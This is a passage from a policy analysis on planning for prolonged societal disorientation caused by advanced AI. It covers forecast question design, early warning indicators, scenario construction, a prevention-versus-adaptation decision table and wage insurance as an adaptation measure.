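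Questions about duration would take years to resolve. A spell that began in 2036 and alternated between disoriented and better years wouldn't reach five disoriented years until 2044. Planners therefore also need a question that resolves every year, such as whether the panel will record 2028 as disoriented. Long before anyone could score the forecasts of duration, planners could use the yearly results to see which forecasters understood the condition.

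Small choices in a question's wording can decide whether an event counts towards the forecast. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count, because the models had already been released, though many people would have called it a restriction on release. A question about disorientation will produce more disputed cases like this than a question about one government order.

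Forecasters also sometimes answer a different question from the one asked. One sceptic in the 2023 study raised a forecast of existential catastrophe partly on realising that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed much later. The sceptic later lowered it, partly after working out that an economy below $1 trillion would probably mean the deaths of about 85 per cent of humanity. It would be sensible to ask forecasters first which of several invented countries meet the rule, and why, so that their reasons reveal any misunderstanding before it affects a forecast.

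Questions about a panel's verdict can also confuse the expected share of votes with the probability of a majority, and the two can be very different. A forecaster who is certain that 60 per cent of a panel will vote "disoriented" should answer 60 if asked for the share, but 100 if asked for the chance of a majority. In LEAP's early waves, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked what percentage of panel members would eventually choose each scenario of AI progress, and initially presented the answers as probabilities. It revised the report after criticism, according to comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*. The model questions need to ask for the chance of a majority.

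Both sides should also approve the panel's members before anyone makes a forecast. In the 2023 study, one question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of existential risk by 2030. It was among the most informative questions for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said the result wouldn't change their forecast at all. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that questions are less useful if they depend on people who seem to belong to one side.

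### Which categories to show

Every way of asking for the probability shifts the answer. In the invented example at the start of this section, a forecaster whose real view was 6 per cent said 14 per cent when disorientation was one of three categories and 19 per cent when it was a yes-or-no question. Breaking the question into steps gives yet another answer. If her 6 per cent came from a 15 per cent chance of society entering disorientation and a 40 per cent chance of the disorientation lasting, the same bias would raise these to 25.5 and 43 per cent, which multiply to about 11 per cent.

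A planner should therefore randomize the categories, so that chance decides which version each forecaster sees. Three versions would be enough:

1. Catastrophe; no catastrophe.
2. Catastrophe; prolonged disorientation without catastrophe; neither.
3. Catastrophe; no catastrophe and a larger national population than in 2026; no catastrophe and a population the same size or smaller.

All three versions should use the same country, deadline and definition of catastrophe. The third adds a category without mentioning disorientation. If the average chance of catastrophe is 22 per cent in version 1 and 17 per cent in both of the others, the number of categories explains the drop. If it is 22 per cent in versions 1 and 3 but 17 per cent in version 2, the mention of disorientation explains the drop. Some forecasters may have been counting long instability as a kind of catastrophe until the new category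 gave them a more suitable option, in which case the lower figure would be a useful correction rather than a bias.

When the number of categories explains the drop, the planner can estimate λ, the strength of the pull towards equal shares. Going from two categories to three lowers the equal share from one half to one third, a difference of one sixth, so λ is six times the drop. A drop of five percentage points gives a λ of 6 × 0.05, or 0.3. To recover the forecasters' real probability of disorientation, the planner subtracts 0.3 × 1/3 from the stated 14.2 per cent and divides the result by 0.7, which gives 6 per cent.

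That calculation assumes the pull is equally strong in every version and for every category, so the corrected number is only a rough guide. It also needs many forecasters. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 20 points, a planner needs about 250 people per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point drop. Even then, λ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. In LEAP's eighth wave, FRI was able to compare 264 experts and superforecasters with their earlier answers. A planner who split a group of that size three ways could reliably detect only drops of about eight points or more.

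Members of the public are easier to recruit in large numbers, but they know less about AI, and Fox and Clemen's results suggest that the list would influence them more. Applying a λ estimated from the public to experts would therefore probably correct too much. With a small expert panel, it is better to publish the answers from each version side by side. If those answers ranged from 11 to 19 per cent, a planner could treat prolonged disorientation as a serious possibility, but should not base a decision on whether its probability is above 15 per cent.

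## Which early signs to watch and how far to trust them

A forecaster might give prolonged disorientation a 12 per cent chance over ten years. That estimate helps a ministry decide whether to prepare, but it does not show whether disorientation is more likely to begin next spring or in 2035. To judge timing, planners need early signs, which are statistics that tend to change or events that tend to happen before disorientation begins.

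Most of the figures a panel would collect measure current conditions. If a government reverses a third of its main rules within three years, firms already can't plan, so the count of reversals confirms the problem rather than predicting it. Uncertainty indices and trust surveys also describe the present, and not very well. Earlier signs give more warning, but the disorientation they point to may never happen.

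An early sign needs a record of changing before trouble and of staying steady when no trouble followed. People who propose warning signs usually show only that the sign changed before trouble. Three methods have existed long enough for outsiders to look for both kinds of evidence.

### Forecasting civil wars and coups

The Political Instability Task Force is a group of researchers whom the CIA funds to forecast political crises. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, described its best-known model. It covers three kinds of event:

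- civil wars, including ethnic and revolutionary wars, with at least 1,000 deaths in all and 100 a year
- "adverse regime changes", mostly abrupt moves from democracy towards authoritarian rule, but also the collapse of a state
- genocides and mass killings of political opponents

The team found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, with one beginning in only about 2 per cent of the country-years it observed. Using a method that doctors use to study rare diseases, it compared 117 cases of countries two years before an episode with 351 cases from the same regions and years that stayed stable. Four variables from a long list of candidates were enough to separate the two groups: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and severe state discrimination against a minority.

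Regime type mattered most. In partial democracies where rival blocs treated politics as winner-take-all, the odds of an episode were more than 30 times those in full autocracies. Inflation, public debt, urbanization and ethnic diversity added nothing once the model included the other four variables.

The model classified just over 80 per cent of both groups correctly. In a harder test, the team then ranked every eligible country for each year from 1995 to 2004, using coefficients estimated only from earlier data.

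| | Episode began two years later | No episode |
|---|---|---|
| Model put the country in the riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| Model put it elsewhere | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 18 of the 21 episodes (86 per cent), but only 7 per cent of its 251 alarms were right. The alarms were still informative, because an episode followed in just 0.3 per cent of cases without one. An aid agency could use them to choose which countries to study more closely, but a government that declared an emergency at every alarm would be wrong 13 times out of 14.

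The test was also a little easier than it looks, because the team had chosen its four variables using data that ran to 2003. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked in the same decade as the test and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explained only part of the decline. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time, which is a reason to doubt that an old model would work in a period of rapid AI progress.

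The model also predicts something other than disorientation. Poland's difficult years after 1989 don't appear among the 141 episodes. Russia's 1990s appear as an ethnic war that began in 1994, although Russians had lost the ability to plan for the future well before that. Goldstone and colleagues classed every OECD member as a full democracy, and rich countries have low infant mortality, so the model would have rated most of them safe no matter how AI was affecting their courts and job markets.

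### The political stress index

Jack Goldstone also devised the second method, which Peter Turchin, one of the builders of the crisis database, developed further. It starts from a comparison with earthquakes. Nobody can predict the trigger, but pressure builds slowly and researchers may be able to measure it. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give the formula as a product of three parts:

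political stress = mass mobilization potential × elite mobilization potential × state fiscal distress

| Part | Formula | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilization potential | (1/w) × (share of people in cities) × (share aged 20 to 29) | w is the typical wage divided by GDP per person |
| Elite mobilization potential | (1/ε) × E/(sN) | ε is average elite income divided by GDP per person, E the size of the elite, and sN the number of government jobs |
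| State fiscal distress | (debt/GDP) × (1 − T) | T is the share of people who trust the government |

The stress index is high when wages lag behind the economy, too many ambitious people compete for too few positions, and a distrusted state is deep in debt. The index is the product of these three parts, so a 25 per cent rise in each nearly doubles it. Overestimating each part by 10 per cent makes the index 33 per cent too high.

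In 2010, Turchin used the index to forecast "a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe over the next decade, even though riots and demonstrations had been declining there for decades. Fuller studies of the United States and Britain later extended the forecast into the 2020s.

Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of news reports that ran to 2018. Riots and anti-government demonstrations had both increased roughly tenfold in the United States, with similar rises in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. They concluded that the forecast was accurate, and it did get the direction right. But most of the new American unrest was peaceful, with five demonstrations for every riot. A march of 100 people was enough to count, and marches can become much more common without any change in a country's tax rules.

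Historians have long doubted this approach. In "Human cycles: History as science" (*Nature*, 2012), Laura Spinney reported that most of them saw history as too full of chance and one-off situations for general laws. The 2020 check doesn't settle that argument. The forecast had no probability attached, and its author helped to assess it. Unrest also rose together in five countries, only two of which had a fitted model. A shared cause, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis or the ease of organizing a protest by phone, would produce the same pattern. Turchin had separately expected a shorter cycle of violence, of about 50 years, to peak in the United States around 2020, so the American rise fits two of his explanations. Turchin and Korotayev did compare their news database with an independent one, but only up to 2010, when the forecast begins.

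The index is also in some tension with Goldstone's other model, in which debt, urbanization and demography did not improve the predictions. They don't strictly conflict, because that model compares many countries over two years, while the index follows one country over decades. Still, a planner should hesitate to treat the index as more than background. If AI raised output faster than wages, the index would rise even if everyone could see the change coming and plan for it.

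### Critical slowing down

The third method comes from the study of lakes, climates and other systems that can change abruptly. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed evidence that a system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small knocks. A simple equation shows what to look for:

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + noise

Here x is how far the system is from normal, and a is the share of that distance left one step later. The noise represents new shocks. If a shock pushes the system 10 units from normal and no others follow, 1.25 units remain three steps later when a is 0.5, but about 7.3 remain when a is 0.9.

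Slow recovery lets shocks pile up. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance V is the same at every step, so V = a²V + noise variance. Rearranging gives:

V = noise variance / (1 − a²)

V is 1.33 times the noise variance (1/0.75) when a is 0.5, and 5.26 times (1/0.19) when a is 0.9. The variance of the fluctuations is thus almost four times as large, although the shocks are no bigger. Each reading also resembles the one before it more closely, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation.

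Shallow lakes suit this method well. They can be clear and full of plants or murky and full of algae, and each condition tends to maintain itself. Nutrients washing in from farmland slowly push a clear lake towards the murky condition. Scientists understand the mechanism, can take frequent samples and can often find a similar lake for comparison. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues added predatory fish to a lake over three years and left the neighbouring lake unchanged. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review from June 2026, calls shallow lakes the strongest theoretical case among the ecosystems it covers.

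O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested warning signals on plankton records from nine lakes. Most of the signals did no better than chance, and few of the abrupt changes were the kind of tipping point the signals are meant to detect. By contrast, *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (2024), a review of case studies, found that most of the warnings had worked. The choice of cases may partly explain the difference. O'Brien and colleagues object that earlier work mostly ignored systems in which nothing happened, and only those systems can reveal false alarms.

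These signals are harder to apply to societies because nobody has shown that a country has two self-maintaining conditions, one orderly and one disoriented, with a tipping point between them. Without a tipping point, there may be no slowing down to detect. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) collects examples of abrupt shifts with no slowing beforehand, including some in which variance fell, and of slowing with no abrupt shift afterwards. Scheffer and colleagues themselves point out that the signals can't reveal a shift caused by a fast, permanent change in outside conditions, and the release of a much more capable AI model might be such a change.

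Stock markets are the nearest thing to a social system with good data. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, studied the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Variance rose before all four, but autocorrelation barely changed. They suggest that the shocks had grown while the market recovered as quickly as before. Variance alone can't distinguish larger shocks from slower recovery. In the equation, doubling the typical size of the shocks multiplies the variance by four, almost exactly the same effect as raising a from 0.5 to 0.9.

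Rising variance gave 16 alarms in 115 years of Dow Jones data, and seven were not close to any known crisis. Guttal and colleagues counted the other nine as successes, whether the crisis came three months or five years later. An investor who sold all their shares five years before the crash of 2000 would have missed most of the boom.

Measurement is also difficult because many social statistics appear only once a year. With 20 yearly readings and a true value of 0.5 for a, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.2. A panel would need decades of data to notice a slowdown, and by then the country would have different institutions. Unlike algae, people can also respond to warnings. Traders who spot a predictable pattern make money from it until it disappears, and a government that heeds a warning may prevent the event and make the warning look false.

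Lakes sometimes flicker between clear and turbid before they shift to a new state. *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition to a eutrophic lake state* (2012) treats this as a second kind of warning, though it notes that researchers have rarely observed such signals in systems that involve people. In a society, flickering hardly works as a warning, because a parliament that switches between permitting and banning AI in hiring is already causing disorientation.

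Recovery time is still worth measuring, even without a theory of tipping points. A panel can measure it directly by recording how long a hospital's computer systems take to return to normal after a cyberattack, or how long a tribunal takes to clear a surge of appeals. If recovery from similar shocks takes longer each time, the institution is running out of spare capacity.

### Possible signs from 2026

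None of the three methods was designed with AI in mind. Several developments linked to AI could be early signs of disorientation, but they are too new to have a track record, and each also has a harmless explanation.

**Entry-level hiring.** Firms can stop hiring juniors long before they dismiss anyone, so trouble in the job market may show up first among people in their early twenties. "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) uses American payroll records to study jobs whose tasks AI can do. It reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. An explanation that doesn't involve AI is that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The study allows for shocks that hit a whole firm, which weakens this explanation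 but doesn't rule it out, since a firm short of money may cut some kinds of junior job first. The figures also predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are a reason to watch this statistic but can't be used to estimate its current level.

Students can plan around a steady fall in hiring, so a collapse one year and a recovery the next would be more worrying.

**Institutions with too much to check.** STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. In November 2026, its public list, "STOC 2027 Submissions", showed 1,665, despite a new limit of five per author. The program committee says in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

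Researchers with better tools may simply have proved more theorems, which a conference ought to welcome. The committee also responded quickly, by publishing authors' names and requiring a video of an author explaining the work. So far this looks like an institution adapting. The warning sign would be a growing queue. Suppose an office can check 1,000 applications a year. It can keep up with 800, but if 1,665 arrive each year, the backlog grows by 665 a year, and after 18 months a new applicant has to wait about a year. A conference can reject papers after a short review or limit submissions again, but a court or a benefits office has much less freedom to turn people away.

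**Breach reports.** Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. "Double Trouble" (Nippon.com, November 2026) reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

But the 830 reports may come from fewer attacks. If thieves break into one company that stores data for 300 others, all 300 may have to report it. Publicity also leads firms to check their systems and find old intrusions, which is an improvement. Sixteen days is also a short period. The evidence would be much stronger if the count stayed high into the spring, even after the regulator had merged reports with the same origin.

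Events whose cause nobody can establish are one early sign. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (November 2026), in "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...", reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organizations are rushing to fix flaws that AI has found, and rushed fixes can break things.

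Several big outages in one week are more likely to be a coincidence than they seem. If big outages happened independently at an average rate of one a week, about one year in six would include a calendar week with five or more. The outages would be evidence of trouble in shared knowledge only if the main parties still gave incompatible accounts of them a year later, after investigators had published their findings.

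All four candidates attracted attention because something had already happened. Among 100 unrelated statistics, each with a 5 per cent chance of an unusual year, about five will look alarming. A panel therefore has to choose its signs and thresholds before the data come in.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose that a country has a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming disoriented, and that a sign is right 80 per cent of the time in both directions. It sounds before 80 per cent of onsets and stays silent in 80 per cent of other years. In 1,000 such years:

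- Disorientation begins in 50, and the sign gives warning of 40.
- Nothing begins in the other 950, but the sign sounds in 190 of them.

Only 40 of the 230 alarms are correct, or 17 per cent, because calm years far outnumber years in which disorientation begins. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since disorientation begins in only 10 of the 770 years without one, or 1.3 per cent.

A second sign of the same quality helps more the more independent it is of the first. If the two err independently, both sound before 32 of the 50 onsets and in 38 of the 950 calm years, so a double alarm is right 32 times out of 70, or 46 per cent. If half the time the second sign just repeats the first, and otherwise responds independently, both sound before 36 onsets and in 114 calm years, and a double alarm is right only 24 per cent of the time. If one sign sounds and the other doesn't, they cancel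 out, and the chance of an onset goes back to 5 per cent.

| Yearly chance of onset | One alarm | Two alarms, partly independent | Two alarms, fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 6% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 24% | 46% |
| 10% | 31% | 40% | 64% |

These results probably overstate how reliable the signs are. A yearly chance of 5 per cent adds up to about 40 per cent over ten years, which is high for a stable country. The 80 per cent is roughly what Goldstone and colleagues achieved for civil wars and coups after decades of data collection, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for any sign of disorientation.

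The 2026 candidates are also far from independent. More capable AI could reduce junior hiring, flood a conference with papers and help thieves break into computers in the same year, whether or not society was about to lose the ability to plan. Four signs with the same cause might therefore provide little more evidence than one. It would be better to combine signs that depend on different things, such as how fast AI is spreading and how quickly institutions recover.

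An alarm that is usually false can still be useful if the response is cheap. A college might add a break clause to a lease on a 17 per cent chance of trouble, but it shouldn't close a department.

### A short watch list

The list below is for the United Kingdom. Its thresholds are starting points based on judgement. Where older data exist, the panel should adjust each threshold until it would have been crossed in no more than one calm year in five.

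| Sign | Source | Threshold | Frequency | Reading that counts against disorientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior jobs in exposed occupations | Payroll records by age and occupation | Employment at ages 22 to 25 moves 10% or more in a year, relative to the least exposed jobs, and official projections missed it | Quarterly | Employment follows the projections, even downwards |
| Checking backlogs | Court and tribunal statistics | Unfinished cases grow for three quarters in a row and exceed a year's decisions | Quarterly | Applications double but waiting times don't rise |
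| Breaches | Reports to the Information Commissioner's Office, with shared origins merged | Three times the level of a year earlier, for two quarters in a row | Quarterly | The count falls back within two quarters |
| Unsettled causes | The panel's list of the ten largest disputed incidents, with official findings | Four or more have no cause that the main parties accept after six months | Twice a year | The parties accept a cause for at least eight |
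| Recovery time | Incident records from hospitals, tax offices and other major services | The median time to return to normal is 50% above its five-year average | Yearly | Shocks become more frequent but recovery is no slower |

The last column matters because a worried panel can read almost anything as a sign of trouble. If applications rose but waiting times held steady, for example, the courts would be coping.

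The list leaves out the political stress index because it moves too slowly to help with timing, and Goldstone's model because its output would hardly change from year to year in a rich democracy.

With five signs, the panel also needs a rule for how many must be present before it raises an alarm. If each sign is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least one will give a false alarm in two calm years out of three. Requiring any two doesn't solve the problem, because there are ten possible pairs, and the alarm would be right only 17 per cent of the time, the same as when watching only one sign. Requiring three raises this to 46 per cent and still catches 94 per cent of onsets. Real signs will do worse because they share some causes, so the panel should require at least three of the five.

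The panel should also record how often each sign crosses its threshold in calm years. A sign that is right in 80 per cent of calm years has only about a 6 per cent chance of crossing its threshold in three or more of the first five. If a sign crosses it that often, the panel should tighten the threshold or replace the sign.

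## How to test plans against it and see whether the category changes a choice

A ministry that receives a warning from the panel will need plans it has already tested. To test them, somebody has to write a disorientation scenario detailed enough for an official to follow a policy through it year by year.

### Writing the scenario

Some shocks pass fairly quickly, as Poland's did in about three years, so a shock alone gives readers no reason to expect prolonged instability. The scenario also needs causal links that keep the instability going, a stated duration and more than one way out. In *The Futures Toolkit*, the UK government recommends building scenarios from critical uncertainties, like the six behind its AI scenarios.

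An invented British example might start in 2029, with AI agents taking over most junior office work within eighteen months. Parliament restricts the use of AI in hiring, and firms stop recruiting until they know how the courts will interpret the law. Unemployment rises. Each party blames a different cause and cites its own figures, and the next government repeals the restrictions. Firms that had begun to comply stop and wait again. This goes on for fifteen years, the single estimate drawn from past cases.

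By 2044 the disorientation could end in three ways. The main parties may agree on one set of job figures and a fixed date every four years for changing AI rules, which would let people plan again. Voters tired of reversals may hand most administration to AI systems and lose much of their say. Or a hostile state may attack while the government is too divided to respond. A test that included only the first ending would overrate plans whose benefits come after order returns.

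The writer can check the links by removing them one at a time. For example, if the next government would still repeal the law even if all the parties accepted the same job figures, then disputed figures aren't prolonging the instability, and the scenario needs a better link.

The British AI scenarios leave out all action by the British government. Doing the same here would remove most of the links, so a writer can leave out only the policy under test. The facilitator's worksheet for the UK Government's *Policy Stress-Testing* tells groups not to change a scenario's logic to make a policy work better.

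Naming the scenario also helps. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* recommends a memorable name of two to four words, so this one could be called "Shifting Ground".

### The middle of three

If a set of three scenarios places disorientation between flourishing and catastrophe, readers may take it as the forecast. "Show three and people always pick the middle one," McKinsey warns. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, lists the same pitfall for any odd number of scenarios. The oil company Shell tried sets of four, three and two, and found that with three, people expected one to be "the forecast", according to a book quoted on the business blog Business901. The three accounts agree, but they are based on practitioners' experience, not experiments.

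The usual way to keep readers from settling on the middle scenario is to add a fourth, but they can still pick a favourite. Climate researchers chose four standard emissions pathways partly because an even number has no clear middle, and people then treated the highest one as the default. Scientific American reports that studies often call it "business-as-usual", although Skeptical Science points out that its designers meant it as a worst case.

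McKinsey also advises against lining scenarios up from good to bad and recommends at least two variables that don't depend on each other. For AI, these could be whether people can plan and whether they keep a say in their future.

| | People keep a say | People lose their say |
|---|---|---|
| People can plan | Flourishing | Orderly disempowerment |
| People can't plan | Prolonged disorientation | Catastrophe |

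Disorientation is now in a corner of the table. The outcomes fit the table only loosely. A pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity and leave elections intact, and people who can't plan may give up their say to get some order. But readers wouldn't see an obvious middle.

Planners disagree about whether to add probabilities to scenarios. McKinsey wants the most likely scenario marked as the base case, while PBL urges care with any statement about likelihood because people tend to use scenarios when they don't understand the mechanisms well. For disorientation, a range seems a fair compromise, since a reader who sees "11 to 19 per cent" beside Shifting Ground is unlikely to mistake that scenario for the expected future.

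### A decision table

Suppose a government has a fixed budget for AI risks. Plan A spends all of it on preventing catastrophe. Plan B moves some of the money to adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking its capabilities and their spread as given. The numbers below are invented.

| | Flourishing | Prolonged disorientation | Catastrophe |
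|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: chance | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Plan A: value | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Plan B: chance | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Plan B: value | 95 | 60 | 0 |

Plan B makes flourishing slightly less likely and slightly poorer, and it adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. In return, a disoriented society is twice as good to live in. Multiplying each value by its chance and adding up gives:

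Plan A: 0.55 × 100 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.10 × 0 = 65.5

Plan B: 0.53 × 95 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.12 × 0 = 71.4

So B wins. Without a separate category for disorientation, A would win whether the planner counted it as flourishing (90 to 83.6) or as catastrophe (55 to 50.4), because neither calculation would include the benefit of adaptation.

A planner could merge disorientation with flourishing and still choose B, as long as she gave the merged outcome its correct average value under each plan. But to work out that average, she would first have to think about disorientation separately.

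Small changes in the estimates would erase B's lead. The two plans would be about equal if adaptation raised the value of disorientation only to 43, or if the chance of disorientation were 18 per cent and the difference were added to the chance of flourishing. At 12 per cent, the figure a forecaster gave in an earlier example, A scores higher, 81.6 to 79.4. A government whose forecasts ranged from 11 to 19 per cent couldn't tell which plan was better.

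### Recoverable harm and permanent loss

Longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, would object to the zero because it makes catastrophe only 30 points worse than a disorientation for which nobody prepared. By the definition in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), even a disaster that killed most people wouldn't be existential if the survivors eventually recovered, so fifteen years of bad planning wouldn't be either.

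If catastrophe has the value c, Plan A is worth 65.5 + 0.10c and Plan B is worth 71.35 + 0.12c. The plans are equal when c is −292.5, and Plan A is again the better choice when c is lower.

That is not an extreme number. At −293, catastrophe is 393 points worse than flourishing, while disorientation under Plan A is 70 points worse. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is more than about 5.6 times as bad as unprepared disorientation should therefore choose A. The objection succeeds with these numbers, because many people who aren't longtermists would think catastrophe is that much worse if it means 800 million deaths.

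But it succeeds only because Plan B makes catastrophe more likely, and Ord's own work offers a reason to question that. He describes existential risk factors, which raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without having to be one. The idea comes from public health. Researchers sort ill health by disease, such as cancer and heart attacks, but they can also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord asks the same about war between great powers. For disorientation, the sum would be:

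contribution = existential risk as things stand − existential risk without disorientation

In the earlier Markov example, which also used invented numbers, removing disorientation would cut the overall chance of catastrophe from 46 to 33 per cent.

This gives longtermists a reason to fund adaptation as a form of prevention. Suppose that Plan B's 0.12 chance of catastrophe in the table left this effect out, and that working courts and benefit offices would lower it by three percentage points by keeping disorientation from turning into catastrophe. Plan B's chances would then be 0.53, 0.38 and 0.09. It would win by about 73 to 65.5, and by more if catastrophe were rated as worse. The choice therefore depends on whether money spent on adaptation prevents more catastrophe than the same money spent directly on prevention. Kasirzadeh and Bales describe ways it might, but nobody has measured the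 effect.

For people living through the period, the harm can be permanent even if humanity recovers. Someone who is fifty when fifteen bad years begin will not get those years back, and the Russian men who died prematurely in the 1990s did not benefit from the later recovery. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) cites studies that link job loss to higher mortality and to worse schooling for the workers' children.

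In the table, this reply amounts to lowering the value of unprepared disorientation. If that value is 0 instead of 30, Plan A is worth only 55, and it is the better choice only if catastrophe is valued below about −818. Someone who counts the whole future of humanity would still choose Plan A, because they might value catastrophe in the negative millions. The table can't settle how much weight to give people who don't exist yet, which is a moral question.

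Helping people alive today could also protect prevention, though. Prevention has to continue for decades, and voters who get no help with their own troubles may elect a government that cancels it.

### Wage insurance in a disoriented country

A decision table lists adaptation as one item, but some adaptation policies would fail in the conditions they are meant for. Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation policies by when they act. Against fake election videos, for instance, a government can make harmful use less likely by criminalising interference, limit the initial harm by helping people verify genuine footage, or remedy the damage, in extreme cases by rerunning the vote. None of these measures requires deciding who may have AI, so they partly avoid Barak's trade-off between control and distribution.

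One remedy is wage insurance, which the United States offered to workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade and then took lower-paid ones. The government paid up to half of the difference in wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one received $5,000 a year.

Hyman and colleagues compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Disability insurance also gets easier to claim at 50, so they removed that effect using workers whose firms had been refused trade assistance. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect was gone after four. Earnings over four years rose by more than $18,000. They estimate the scheme more than paid for itself through extra tax and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Evidence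 from Canada and Germany is less encouraging, but those schemes were smaller and had obstacles such as a 26-week deadline for finding a full-time job.

One feature suits disorientation very well. Retraining requires people to foresee where the jobs will be, and wage insurance doesn't.

Planners using the template in the UK Government's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) mark each policy in each scenario as robust, in need of modification or unworkable. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) suggests asking what might "break" a policy, and warns of confirmation bias. It would make sense for people who didn't design the policy to do the testing. In Shifting Ground, they would find several things that could break the American scheme.

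**Disputed data.** Workers could get help only if the Department of Labor agreed that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Its investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. GAO's *Information on the 1974 Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance Program Certification Process* (1982), an audit for Congress, found that the department denied about 60 per cent of the petitions it investigated in 1980 and about 85 per cent in 1981. The cases may have been weaker in 1981, but workers could not have planned around such a change.

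AI's part in a layoff may be even harder to establish. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* examines six American bills and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Other proposals have the same problem. Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* (2025) recommends wage insurance for workers "displaced by AI", along with an income guarantee in case joblessness lasts. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) describes a House bill that would tax AI companies and pay for jobs if AI causes mass unemployment.

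The simplest change is to insure every lost job, whatever the reason. This would cost more, but officials would need only a record of the old and new wages.

**Overloaded agencies.** According to the AI company Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026), many American states run unemployment insurance on old systems that could not keep up during the pandemic. They took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Even in calmer times, eligible workers miss out because of confusing rules and complicated forms, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. A tax office that already receives payroll data could compare wages and pay the insurance without an application. The payments would still need a cap and checks, because an employer and a worker could agree to report a lower wage.

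**Unstable rules.** The American scheme ended despite its good results. The Department of Labor has been unable to certify new workers since July 2022, when the wider trade programme's termination took effect. *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024) counts 995 petitions, covering 150,058 workers, that the department was not allowed to investigate. A similar termination is probably the most likely way for wage insurance to fail in Shifting Ground. A law could guarantee that anyone already receiving payments keeps them for the full term. A later parliament could repeal the guarantee, but it would have to take money from identifiable people.

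**Repeated job loss.** Suppose the worker on $40,000 loses that job as well and finds another at $32,000. If the insurance is based on her last wage, she gets $4,000 a year. If it is based on her original $50,000, she gets $9,000, ignoring the cap. The first rule gives her less protection as her losses grow. The second becomes expensive if it runs for fifteen years, so a government might lower the reference wage gradually.

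Scale is the hardest problem. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for the American scheme, so employers had no reason to change what they paid. If most workers were insured, employers might offer less, knowing that the state would cover half of any drop in pay, and insured workers might take jobs that would otherwise have gone to others. Hyman and colleagues warn that their cost estimate doesn't account for effects like these. A planner should mark universal wage insurance as promising but unproven, even after the modifications.

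The trigger for extra help also matters. Anthropic proposes offering wage insurance at about 5 per cent unemployment, adding broader income support at about 10 per cent, and raising the insurance's caps and duration if unemployment passes historical peaks. The company has an interest in how governments respond to AI, but a graduated plan is sensible, and it also recommends watching wages and labour force participation. In Shifting Ground, however, unemployment might swing between 6 and 11 per cent, so the broader income support could keep starting and stopping, which would make it even harder for people to plan. To avoid this, extra support could start quickly and end only after two better years in a row.

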